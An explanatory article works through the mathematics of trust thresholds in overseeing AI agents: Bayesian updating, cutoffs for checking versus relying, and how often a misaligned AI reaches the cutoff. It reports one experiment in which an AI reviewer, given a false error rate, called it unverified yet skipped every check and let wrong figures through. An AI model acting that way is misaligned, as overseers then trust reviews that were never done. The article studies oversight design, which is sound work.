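# Trust thresholds in human oversight of AI: when a belief cutoff leads a person to start relying on an AI system

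## What a trust threshold is

In human oversight of AI, a trust threshold is the level of belief in an AI system at which a person stops checking its work and starts to rely on it. Below that level, the person checks each result or doesn't use the AI. The models behind the idea come from economics and game theory, where they describe people who delegate work to someone whose motives they are unsure of. These models have a new use now that people give long runs of tasks to AI agents, which are systems that act (run code, send messages, change files) as well as answer questions.

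In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, the software engineer Simon Willison (2026) writes that he used to keep a firm line between "vibe coding", where a person never looks at the code, and professional work with AI agents, where an engineer answers for the quality of the result. As the agents got more reliable, he noticed that he no longer reviewed every line they wrote, even for production software. He was confident that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would get routine jobs right, such as a web endpoint that runs a database query and returns the results. He compared this with using a service built by another team in a large company, where you read the documentation and look at the source code only if something breaks. He was still uneasy, because he thought that each time the agent did well without close monitoring, the risk grew that he would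 later trust it at the wrong moment.

Willison doesn't date the change or put a number on his confidence. With a threshold model, we can express that confidence as a number and calculate the round in which it became high enough for him to start relying on the AI.

### The repeated interaction

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when they see a need to. Checking is part of monitoring, and means spending time, effort or money to find out whether the AI did a task properly. Delegation means handing a task to the AI, with or without checking the result. Reliance is delegation without checking each result, so an engineer who gives an agent every task but reads every line it returns is delegating without relying on it.

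Usage of "delegation" varies. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) use it to mean accepting the AI's output as it stands, which is much closer to reliance. They contrast it with consultation, where a person asks the AI for ideas but makes the final decision.

In the simple model, an AI is either aligned, meaning it pursues the human's goals, or misaligned, meaning it does not. The human cannot see which type they are dealing with. Misaligned AIs here include both those that want to harm the human and those that just have other goals. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025), which studies an AI that advises on medical treatment, assumes that the misaligned type wants to hurt the person it advises.

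The two-type model oversimplifies by leaving out AI systems that mean well but are bad at the job, and many real failures presumably come from such systems. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) allows for this case by letting the AI's honesty and ability vary separately.

Arghal and colleagues picture a software engineer who receives feature requests one after another and decides each time whether to give the request to a coding agent or write the feature herself. Stripped of its details, an interaction of this sort runs as follows:

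1. The person starts with a prior, the probability she gives to the AI being aligned before she has observed any round.
2. The AI does a task.
3. She observes something about the result.
4. She revises her belief in the light of it.
5. She compares the revised belief with the cutoff.
6. She chooses how to treat the next task: rely on the AI, or check its work, or leave it out.

The revised belief then becomes the prior for the next task. Reliance need not be permanent, because a bad result can bring the belief back below the cutoff, provided that the person still sees results.

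### A running example

*AI Alignment as a Game*, a chapter of an online textbook with worked code in the programming language R, supplies a set of numbers small enough to follow by hand. Relying on an aligned AI pays the human +3, relying on a misaligned one pays −2, and not using the AI pays 0. An aligned AI produces a good result with probability 0.9 and a misaligned one with probability 0.3. The prior is 0.5. (These payoffs put the cutoff at 0.4.)

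The payoffs depend on the type of AI, not on the result of a single round. An aligned AI still fails one time in ten, so +3 is best read as an average over its good and bad rounds.

The example makes several assumptions. The AI's type never changes. Given that type, rounds are independent, so one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The human knows the rates 0.9 and 0.3, sees the result of every round whatever she chose to do, and can always tell a good result from a bad one. The AI behaves the same whether or not someone is watching. Nobody reviewing real software has all of these conditions, but the example is useful because each assumption can later be relaxed separately to show its effect.

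### Revising a belief with odds

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a belief should change when evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, where odds are a probability divided by its complement. A belief of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and a belief of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is from an aligned AI than from a misaligned one. The rule is then a single multiplication:

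new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

This follows from the usual form of the rule, which multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would produce the observation. It then divides by the overall chance of the observation so that the two probabilities add up to one. This divisor is the same for both types, so dividing one type's probability by the other's cancels it.

In the running example, a good result has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3, so it multiplies the odds by 3. A bad result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7 = 1/7, so it divides the odds by 7. Starting from odds of 1 to 1, one good result gives odds of 3 to 1, or a belief of 0.75, and one bad result gives odds of 1 to 7, or a belief of 0.125.

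Counting systems gives the same answer. Suppose there are 100 AI systems, 50 aligned and 50 misaligned, and each does one task. The aligned ones produce 45 good results and the misaligned ones 15, so 45 of the 60 systems with a good result are aligned, a share of 0.75. Of the 40 systems with a bad result, 5 are aligned, a share of 0.125.

A bad result shifts belief more than a good one because aligned systems rarely fail, while a misaligned AI in this example does good work fairly often. It takes two good results (a factor of 9) to make up for one bad one.

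The order of results doesn't change the final belief. A good result followed by a bad one takes the odds from 1 to 3 to 3/7, a belief of 0.3, and the reverse order gives the same belief. Biswas and colleagues call this path independence, meaning that an ideal reasoner reaches the same belief whether independent pieces of evidence arrive one by one or all together.

### Belief, weight and checking

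People who write about trust in AI mean different things by the word, which causes a lot of confusion about thresholds.

Trust can mean a belief, such as the 0.75 that the person in the example holds after one good result. Biswas and colleagues measured a related belief, about how accurate the AI is, and found that it was the main influence on whether participants accepted the AI's output.

Trust can also mean the weight a person gives to the AI's advice. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. In their model, a worker combines her own evidence with the AI's, and trust is a multiplier on the AI's evidence. A multiplier of 1 gives the AI's evidence full weight, and anything lower is undertrust. They estimated a multiplier of 0.285 from data on 643 workers who answered multiple-choice questions with the help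 of a language model.

The multiplier acts on the logarithm of the odds, so its effect is larger than it may seem. Suppose the AI's evidence favours an answer by 9 to 1 and the worker has no evidence either way. Her final odds are 9 to 1 at full weight and 3 to 1 at half weight, because halving the logarithm of the odds means taking their square root. At a weight of 0.285, they are about 1.9 to 1, a probability of roughly 0.65. Kong and colleagues state that this discount is behavioural, applied after the worker has updated, and does not represent any belief about the AI. She might think the AI is excellent and still rely on it only lightly.

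Trust can also mean checking less. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define it this way in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, building on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that trust saves people the effort of working out everything that might go wrong. They object that psychological definitions depend on an inner state that an outsider may be unable to observe, in a person or in a language model. An outsider can, however, see whether somebody is checking.

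A trust threshold requires trust in the sense of belief, meaning the probability a person assigns to the AI being aligned. She needs this probability to weigh the gain from relying on an aligned AI against the loss from relying on a misaligned one. The weight she gives the AI's advice doesn't provide it. That weight also changes gradually, so it doesn't identify a round in which she starts relying on the AI. Reduced checking is a result of the comparison, so it can't also be an input.

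Reduced checking is nearly all that an observer can see, though, and inferring a belief from it is risky. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% per review. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely. In a threshold model, however, a person whose belief has passed the cutoff also inspects less, and doing so is reasonable given her belief. The fall in comments is therefore consistent with either habit or a crossed threshold. A measure of whether the code had improved could distinguish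 the two, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked one.

Another difficulty is that people can check an AI system in several ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a coding agent's user can watch both the code it writes and the actions it takes along the way, some of which leave no trace in the code. A developer may study one and approve the other without review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they did less of one kind of checking and more of another. A claim that someone now relies on a system should therefore specify which check she has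 stopped making.

### A cutoff on belief and a cutoff on a count

A trust threshold can also be based on a simple tally. In Perret and colleagues' version, an agent counts its partner's cooperative moves, subtracts the uncooperative ones, and checks only occasionally once the difference exceeds a set number. The tally takes little effort to keep and needs no prior or likelihood ratios, which suits the agents of limited reasoning power that they have in mind.

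For an unbroken run of good results, the two rules can lead a person to start relying on the system at the same point. If every good result multiplies the odds by the same factor, which is 3 in the running example, then the odds after n good results are the prior odds times 3 to the power n. Belief rises with every round, so any cutoff on belief is reached after a certain number of good rounds. That number depends on the prior, so two people with the same cutoff on belief but different priors need different numbers of good rounds.

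Failures pull the two apart. Starting from even odds, each of these records has exactly one more good result than bad:

| Good results | Bad results | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 to 7 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 2 | 27 to 49 | 0.36 |

The tally cannot tell these records apart, but with the cutoff at 0.4 the last of them falls on the other side of the line. (There is a special case in which the tally works even with failures. If the two types' rates of good results add up to one, say 0.9 and 0.1, then a bad result undoes precisely one good one.)

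A similar problem arises when some tasks reveal more about an agent than others. Willison writes that the agent kept "proving itself" on straightforward things. A tally counts each of those successes in full, but a person's belief that the agent is trustworthy should hardly change if a misaligned agent would have done the same easy tasks equally well. A long record of such successes may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

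### Exactly at the cutoff

When belief sits exactly on the cutoff, relying and not relying are equally good on average. In the game that Arghal and colleagues analyse, the user may then delegate with any probability. Fudenberg and Liang consider whether to treat a patient whose chance of benefiting is exactly one half, and they break the tie in favour of treating. The code in *AI Alignment as a Game* requires belief to be strictly above the cutoff, so a tie leads to not relying.

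From here on, reliance begins when belief is at or above the cutoff. A strict rule would require belief to be above it. The choice makes no difference in the running example, because the prior of 0.5 is already above the cutoff of 0.4 and belief never equals 0.4 exactly. A belief of 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3, which can't be reached from odds of 1 to 1 by multiplying by 3 and dividing by 7. The choice would matter for someone who started at odds of 2 to 9, a belief of about 0.18. One good result would bring her odds to exactly 2 to 3, and she would start relying then, while under the strict rule she would wait for another good result.

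## How gains, losses and checking costs set the cutoff

The cutoff of 0.4 in the running example comes from the payoffs alone. Write G for what the person gains by relying on an aligned AI, L for what she loses by relying on a misaligned one, and p for her belief that the AI is aligned. Not using the AI pays 0. On average, relying pays

pG − (1 − p)L

She breaks even when the two terms are equal, and solving for p gives the cutoff:

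p = L/(G + L)

With G = 3 and L = 2, the cutoff is 2/5, or 0.4. At that belief she expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 in gains and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in losses.

Expressed as odds, the cutoff is L to G, so only the ratio of loss to gain matters. A gain of 300 and a loss of 200 give the same cutoff, 0.4, as a gain of 3 and a loss of 2. If the gain is 3 but the loss is 297, the cutoff rises to 297/300, or 0.99. With a gain of 3, someone who is 90% sure that a coding agent is aligned should therefore rely on it if she stands to lose 2, but not if she stands to lose 297.

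G and L are measured against what she would get without the AI. If she could earn 1 by doing the task herself, an aligned AI would leave her only 2 better off and a misaligned one would leave her 3 worse off, so the cutoff rises to 3/5. She has to be more sure of the AI when her alternative is better.

### Adding the option to check

She can also let the AI do the task and check the result, at a cost of c. If the check catches every bad result, she loses only c when the AI is misaligned and gets the full gain minus c when it is aligned.

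| Choice | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not using the AI | 0 | 0 |
| Checking | G − c | −c |
| Relying | G | −L |

Checking yields pG − c on average, so it is better than not using the AI when p is above c/G. Relying saves her the checking cost c but adds an expected loss of (1 − p)L, so it is better than checking when (1 − p)L is less than c, that is, when p is above 1 − c/L.

With c = 0.5, these cutoffs are 0.167 and 0.75. She does not use the AI below 0.167, checks between the two cutoffs, and relies on it at 0.75 or above.

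The option to check has raised the reliance cutoff from 0.4 to 0.75. At the prior of 0.5, relying still pays 0.5 on average, which is better than nothing, but checking pays 1. She would have relied on the AI from the start if she couldn't check it, and now she has a reason to wait. (One good result takes her belief to exactly 0.75, which counts as reaching the cutoff.)

The two cutoffs move towards each other as checking gets more expensive:

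| Cost of a check | Checking starts at | Relying starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two cutoffs meet when c = GL/(G + L), which is 1.2 here. If a check costs more than that, checking is never the best choice and the single cutoff of 0.4 applies again.

The last column implies that a person may be right, by her own payoffs, to start relying on an agent without having learned anything new about it. If the agent starts to submit 5,000-line changes instead of 50-line ones, each check takes more work, which lowers the level of belief at which it makes sense to stop checking.

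The checking band is less likely to close when the stakes are high. With a gain of 3, a loss of 297 and a check that costs 0.5, the reliance cutoff is about 0.998. The band closes only when the cost of a check reaches 2.97, nearly the whole gain.

### The medical origin of the two cutoffs

Pauker and Kassirer introduced the pair of cutoffs in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), for doctors who are unsure whether a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat without testing above a "test-treatment" threshold, and run the test and follow its result between the two. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces the simpler case, a single threshold for a doctor with no further test available, to 1975. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) derive the formula for that single threshold in *The therapeutic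 threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. It is L/(G + L), where, in medical terms, G is the benefit of treating a sick patient and L is the harm of treating a healthy one.

A check on an AI's work lets the person throw out a bad result, whereas a medical test only gives evidence about the patient. Even a free test is therefore worth running only if its result could change the decision. In the running example, suppose the person can't check results but can watch one free trial run before deciding whether to rely on the AI. With the cutoff at 0.4, a good result (which triples her odds) raises her belief to the cutoff only if she starts at about 0.18 or more. A bad result (which divides her odds by 7) takes her below the cutoff only if she starts under about 0.82. Outside that range she would make the same choice whatever she saw, so the trial has no value for this decision, though it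 may still help with later ones.

Doctors don't appear to use the formula's thresholds. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, the calculated threshold for treating a common form of tuberculosis was around 2–3%, yet most doctors said they would not treat below a 20–50% probability of disease. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about a death caused by unnecessary treatment than about one caused by untreated disease. In a study from Rwanda, the calculated threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9% when the researchers included cost and regret in the calculation.

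Something similar may be true of people who oversee AI. An engineer who would be blamed for a failure she let through has more to lose than the damage itself, so her L is larger and her cutoff is higher. An outsider who counts only the damage will think she is too cautious.

The formula also assumes that the stakes don't change with the belief. *The threshold model revisited* separately treats the medical case in which probabilities and payoffs depend on each other. Such dependence seems likely with AI, because people who trust a system more may give it bigger jobs. The loss then grows with the belief, and the cutoff rises as the person approaches it.

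### When checking stops paying

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a rule for when to stop checking, and measures all the costs in minutes. A worker receives a draft from an AI, knows how often such drafts contain an error, and decides how long to look for one. Looking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below

average time to find an error / (cost of an error that gets through − cost of repairing it)

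If it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with it later, the cutoff is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

This has the same form as the reliance rule above. In that rule, the person relies on the AI when the probability of misalignment (1 − p) is at most the cost of a check divided by the loss it prevents (c/L).

The main difference is that Lijo's worker chooses how long to check as well as whether to check. The best checking time shrinks gradually as the AI improves, from about 11.5 minutes at an error rate of 8.5% to 3.5 minutes at 1.7% and zero at 0.85%. Throughout that range, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in them, because the worker checks less as the AI gets better. That share falls only if the AI keeps improving after the worker has stopped checking.

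A worker loses more time by underestimating the AI's error rate than by overestimating it. With the same figures, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more accurate than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per task, counting the errors dealt with later, while one who thinks it is ten times less accurate loses about 7 minutes. However, confirming that an AI's error rate is below the cutoff is slow. A worker has to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors to be 95% confident.

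Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs that another AI model had drafted. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and Lijo had planted errors in some of them. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600, so a full check, at 27 minutes, saved time on average when the error rate was above 4.5%. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it switched to checking every figure near that point. It checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews at a 2% error rate, and it checked every figure in 54% of reviews at 5% and in all reviews from 10% upwards.

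In 96% of these reviews, the reviewer looked up either all nine figures or none. This is closer to the running example, in which the person either checks or relies, than to the gradual change the model predicts. Partial checking did have some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

Lijo also told the reviewer that the error rate was 3% when it was actually 30%. The reviewer then checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% rate unverified but still checked nothing.

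The experiment used one model and wrote the costs into its instructions, so it can't show how reviewers behave when they have to estimate the costs themselves. It does show that a sensible cutoff doesn't protect a reviewer whose belief is badly wrong.

### Belief about the AI and the forecast for one task

Lijo's worker needs an error rate, while the person in the running example has a belief about the AI's type. These are different quantities. If an aligned AI succeeds with probability a and a misaligned one with probability b, the forecast for the next task is

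pa + (1 − p)b

At a belief of 0.5, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the forecast is 0.6.

Suppose that a task is worth handing over only if it will succeed with probability at least q. Setting the forecast equal to q and solving for p gives the cutoff on the type:

p = (q − b)/(a − b)

The cutoff is 0.5 for q = 0.6 and 0.83 for q = 0.8. For q = 0.9 it is 1, so she would have to be certain that the AI is aligned. For q = 0.95 the formula gives 1.08, which no belief can reach, because even an aligned AI fails one time in ten. More evidence about the AI's goals will not change that failure rate, so she needs a more capable AI, an easier task or a check. If q is below 0.3, even an AI that she knows to be misaligned is good enough.

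If a success gains g and a failure loses l, applying the break-even formula to results gives the required probability of success, q = l/(g + l). In the running example, a gain of about 3.83 from success and a loss of 4.5 from failure reproduce the average payoffs of +3 for an aligned AI and −2 for a misaligned one. The required probability of success is then 0.54, and the cutoff for the belief that the AI is aligned is (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.4, as before.

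The reliance cutoff of 0.75 is a simplification because it ignores the benefit of catching an aligned AI's occasional failures. If a check costs 0.5 and saves 4.5 whenever it catches a failure by either type of AI, relying is better only when the chance of failure is below 0.5/4.5, or 11%. Since an aligned AI fails 10% of the time, a person would need a belief of about 0.98 that the AI is aligned before relying on it. From here on, 0.75 serves as the cutoff with checking because it is easier to follow, but someone who checks for ordinary mistakes as well as misalignment should require a higher belief.

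### One kind of task or every task

People often give an agent standing permission to do many tasks. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) argue that the trust this requires depends heavily on how broad the permission is. They compare a person's own decisions with those of an agent that may differ from her in the accuracy of its beliefs, its goals, and the options available to it.

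Universal delegation means being willing to hand over any decision at all. Herrmann and colleagues prove that this takes near-perfect alignment. If the person learned exactly what the agent believed and wanted, she would have to share its preference between any two options. The intuition is that if they disagreed about even one pair, a task that offered just those two options would be one she should keep for herself. (The proof assumes that the range of possible decisions is rich enough to include such tasks.)

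Delegation in a particular context only has to leave a person better off on the tasks she expects there. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob decide whether to open boxes that may contain gains or losses. They have the same beliefs and follow the same rule, but Alice can open three boxes and Bob can open two more, neither of which can contain a loss. If every box is equally likely to come up, Alice earns about 0.67 per box on average and Bob earns 1.9. Even if Bob charged her a fee of 1, a small misalignment because she would rather not pay it, she would still do better by delegating.

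In another example, a box holds −5, 3 or 8. Unlike Alice, Bob knows one value that is not in it, but he values each outcome either 4 higher or 3 lower than she does. Alice can expect 2 if she opens the box herself and about 1.92 if she leaves the choice to Bob, so his extra knowledge doesn't quite make up for his different goals.

The break-even cutoff also depends on whether the person judges tasks one by one or as a set. Suppose an AI will do 1,000 tasks, each with a gain of 3 if the AI is aligned. The loss if it is misaligned is 2 on 999 of the tasks and 297 on the other. If the person wants relying on the AI to be worthwhile on every task, she needs a belief of 0.99 that it is aligned. If she only wants to come out ahead over the whole set, the average loss is about 2.3 and a belief of about 0.43 is enough.

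That lower figure depends on the dangerous task staying rare. A misaligned agent with some choice of subtasks could seek it out, and one with wider access could meet dangerous tasks that the person would never have faced. Herrmann and colleagues similarly point out that an agent with more options can put the person in worse situations as well as better ones. It seems safer not to permit the task with a loss of 297 than to average its loss with the others.

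### Which cases to hand over first

Fudenberg and Liang conclude that a person who is unsure of an AI's alignment should start by using it in cases where she doesn't already know what to do. In the April 2026 version of their paper, a hospital sorts patients by age and knows only what share of each group a treatment would help. Treating a patient counts as +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it doesn't, so without the AI the hospital treats everyone in a group if the share is at least one half, and otherwise no one. An AI with more data could choose individual patients to treat, which could make the results better or worse.

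As safeguards, the hospital can fix the fraction of each group that receives treatment, and it can limit how sharply the AI distinguishes patients by choosing which data the AI sees. The hospital also decides how much weight to put on the best case relative to the worst. As the weight on the best case rises, the hospital starts to rely on the AI in the groups whose treated fraction is closest to one half.

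| Age group | Share whom treatment would help | Best-case weight above which the hospital uses the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 40–75 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Over 75 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

The weights in the last column come from applying the break-even formula to these payoffs. The hospital would otherwise treat everyone in the youngest group, and it gives the AI just enough data to pick out a few patients to leave untreated. In the best case, the treatment would have harmed these patients, and the hospital gains 1 for each. In the worst case, the limits on the data mean that they have about the group's average chance of benefiting, and the hospital loses 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 for each. The cutoff is 0.04/1.04, or roughly 0.04. The hospital would otherwise leave the over-75s untreated, and the worst case is treating patients with a 10% chance of benefiting. The hospital then loses 0.8 for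 each, and the cutoff is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44.

The best-case weight differs slightly from a belief in alignment because it also assumes that the data turn out to be as informative as the limits allow, but the same reasoning applies. A person whose own decision is little better than a coin toss can gain a lot from a good adviser and lose little from a bad one. This is consistent with Willison's habit of trusting his agent with routine code first. The cutoff is low for routine code because the loss is small, and it is low for the youngest patients because the hospital's own rule achieves so little for them.

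### Several levels of autonomy

Many systems offer more choices than checking and relying. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A person who can choose among several levels needs a cutoff for each step up.

Suppose that the person in the running example can also skim the result, which costs 0.2 and prevents half of the loss from a misaligned AI. Skimming pays 3p − (1 − p) − 0.2 on average, and comparing this with the other choices gives a ladder:

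| Belief | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.17 | Not using the AI |
| 0.17 to 0.70 | Checking fully |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | Skimming |
| 0.80 and above | Relying |

The new rung has pushed the reliance cutoff up from 0.75 to 0.80, because relying now has to beat a cheaper kind of check.

Spot checks are never better than both checking everything and relying on the system without checking. Checking a random half of the results incurs half of the full checking cost and prevents half of the loss, so its payoff is always the average of the other two. Skimming does better because it prevents half of the loss for less than half of the checking cost. Spot checks need some other justification, such as the information they provide for later rounds.

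Designers of agent systems have started to build such ladders. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires an agent to pass more test scenarios, with a higher pass mark, for each step up in autonomy. The paper presents this as a design rule without proving it. In the simple model, the rising order follows from the payoffs. A level with less protection loses more when the AI is misaligned, so its payoff depends more on the AI being aligned. As belief in alignment rises, the best choice can therefore only move towards less protection.

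*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) sets an agent's level of autonomy separately for each skill. The agent may be limited to drafting, or it may act after a human approves, act with spot checks, or act freely with a later audit. On the same call, a sales agent could assess a potential customer on its own but only draft its side of a contract negotiation. This fits the break-even formula, since a bad contract costs far more than a misjudged customer. The design mostly leaves open how results should move a skill from one level to the next, which a belief cutoff would specify.

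*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets different rules for raising and lowering a skill's autonomy. A skill gains autonomy only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded approval, but loses it automatically when quality drops. A plain cutoff would use the same level of belief for both changes. Separate rules make sense if too much autonomy does more damage than too little, or if the designer doubts that the system measures its own quality well.

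### Whether graded trust has a cutoff

In these models, the cutoff is sharp even though trust comes in degrees, because the person has to choose one action or the other. She can be 74% or 76% sure, but she either opens the file or doesn't. *How do physicians decide to treat* describes the same assumption in medicine, that there must be some probability at which a doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. Such a point exists as long as each option is the better one at some level of belief.

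More levels of autonomy make the steps smaller, and if the person can choose any amount of checking, the steps disappear. In Lijo's model, the best checking time changes smoothly but still reaches zero at a definite error rate, because the first minute of checking has only a modest chance of finding anything. If a quick glance took almost no time and revealed a great deal, it would always be worthwhile, and the person would never stop checking altogether. The objection holds for checks of that kind. Presumably many engineers never stop glancing at what an agent has done, but at some point give up careful line-by-line review.

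A reader may instead object that nobody knows their own belief to two decimal places. How much this matters depends on the stakes. When the stakes are low, a small misjudgement near the cutoff does little harm, because checking and relying are almost equally good there. If the person in the running example starts to rely on the AI at 0.70 when she should have waited for 0.75, she loses 0.1 per round on average. With a possible loss of 297, starting 0.05 too early loses her nearly 15 per round, about five times what she could gain.

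## How the cutoff fixes the round at which reliance begins

Once a person knows her cutoff, she can work out how many good results it will take to reach it. In the running example, a good result multiplies the odds that the AI is aligned by 3, and a bad one divides them by 7. Logarithms make this easier to follow over many rounds because they turn multiplication into addition. A good result adds 1.10 to the natural logarithm of the odds, and a bad one subtracts 1.95.

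Taking the natural logarithm of the odds makes belief a running total. A person with a prior of 0.5 has even odds, so her total starts at 0. A cutoff of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, which have a logarithm of 4.60. She starts to rely on the AI when her total first reaches 4.60.

Alan Turing added up evidence in the same way when he was breaking ciphers. In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, he measured evidence in "decibans", where adding 10 decibans multiplies the odds by ten. In one example, he works out the odds that a man died of heart failure. The starting odds of 1 to 4 count as -6 decibans, and three facts about the man add 4.3, 3.8 and 10. The total is 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1. In these units, a good result from the AI adds 4.8 decibans and a bad one subtracts 8.5.

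### An unbroken run of good results

After n good results in a row, the odds are the prior odds times 3 to the power n. Setting this equal to the cutoff odds and taking logarithms gives the starting round, which is the number of observed rounds after which reliance begins:

starting round = log(cutoff odds / prior odds) / log(likelihood ratio of a good result), rounded up

Suppose the prior is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.99, and each good result triples the odds. The number of good results needed to reach the cutoff is then ln 99 / ln 3, or 4.60/1.10, which is 4.18 and rounds up to 5. Four good results raise the odds to 81 to 1, a belief of 0.988, which is still below the cutoff. The fifth raises them to 243 to 1, a belief of 0.996.

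| Cutoff | Cutoff odds | Before rounding | Good rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 2.68 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.18 | 5 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.29 | 7 |

Each further nine in the cutoff adds about the same number of rounds. Going from 0.99 to 0.999, or from 0.999 to 0.9999, makes the required odds about ten times higher. This adds 2.30 to the logarithm of the odds, which takes 2.1 rounds at 1.10 per good result. A cutoff of 0.9999 takes nine good rounds to reach, and a cutoff of exactly 1 cannot be reached in any number of rounds.

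High stakes therefore delay reliance only a little in the running example. With a gain of 3 and no option to check, raising the possible loss from 2 to 297 moves the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.99, but the starting round only from 0 to 5. The delay is short because the evidence in the example is very strong. Real results seldom triple the odds, and with weaker evidence it takes more rounds to reach each additional nine in the cutoff, such as going from 0.9 to 0.99.

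Because rounds come in whole numbers, small differences in the cutoff often don't change when reliance begins. Starting from a prior of 0.5, any cutoff from just above 0.988 up to 0.996 requires five good results. An engineer who requires 0.99 and one who requires 0.995 will therefore start relying on the AI in the same round if it makes no mistakes.

### When the AI sometimes fails

An aligned AI in the example fails one time in ten, so many records contain a failure before the cutoff. Here is one such record, with a cutoff of 0.99 and a failure in the third round:

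| Round | Result | Running total | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Good | 1.10 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Good | 2.20 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Bad | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| 4 | Good | 1.35 | 3.9 | 0.79 |
| 5 | Good | 2.45 | 11.6 | 0.92 |
| 6 | Good | 3.55 | 34.7 | 0.972 |
| 7 | Good | 4.65 | 104.1 | 0.990 |

The failure cancels nearly two good results, so reliance starts in round 7 instead of round 5. With the same record, someone with a cutoff of 0.9 would have started to rely on the AI after round 2, gone back to checking after round 3, and started relying on it again after round 5.

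The round in which the failure occurs doesn't affect the final belief, but it can affect when reliance begins. If the failure occurs in any of the first five rounds, the person with a cutoff of 0.99 can't start relying on the AI until at least round 7. If the first five results are all good, she is already relying on the AI when the failure occurs.

For an aligned AI, the average step per round is the sum of each possible step times its probability, which is 0.9 × 1.10 − 0.1 × 1.95, or 0.79. Dividing the distance of 4.60 by 0.79 gives 5.8, so an aligned AI takes about 6 rounds on average to reach a cutoff of 0.99. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* derives this kind of estimate from Wald's lemma, by which the average total at the stopping point equals the average step times the average number of rounds.

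The estimate is slightly low because it assumes that the total stops exactly at the cutoff. The last good result usually carries the total past it, as when the odds jump from 81 to 243, and the exact average is 6.6 rounds. Most aligned AIs take fewer rounds than that, but a few take many more. About 59% reach 0.99 in five rounds and another 27% in seven. (None gets there in six, because an AI that fails once needs six good results to reach the cutoff.) About 6% take more than ten rounds, so an engineer who is still checking an agent's work after a dozen rounds may just have had bad luck with a good agent.

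### How often a misaligned AI reaches the cutoff

A misaligned AI's total falls by 1.03 per round on average, but some misaligned AIs have a lucky run at the start. There is a limit on how often this leads to false trust, which means reaching the cutoff with an AI that is in fact misaligned. If the model is right, the probability that a misaligned AI ever reaches the cutoff, however long the person watches, is at most

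prior odds / cutoff odds

From a prior of 0.5, that is 1/9, or 11%, for a cutoff of 0.9, and 1/99, or 1%, for a cutoff of 0.99.

The proof is short. Suppose that the AI is misaligned. Its next result triples the odds with probability 0.3 and divides them by 7 with probability 0.7, so on average the odds are multiplied by

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1

The likelihood ratio of a good result is 0.9/0.3, so multiplying it by the misaligned AI's rate of good results, 0.3, gives the aligned AI's rate, 0.9. The same calculation for bad results gives the aligned AI's rate of 0.1. The aligned AI's two rates always add up to one.

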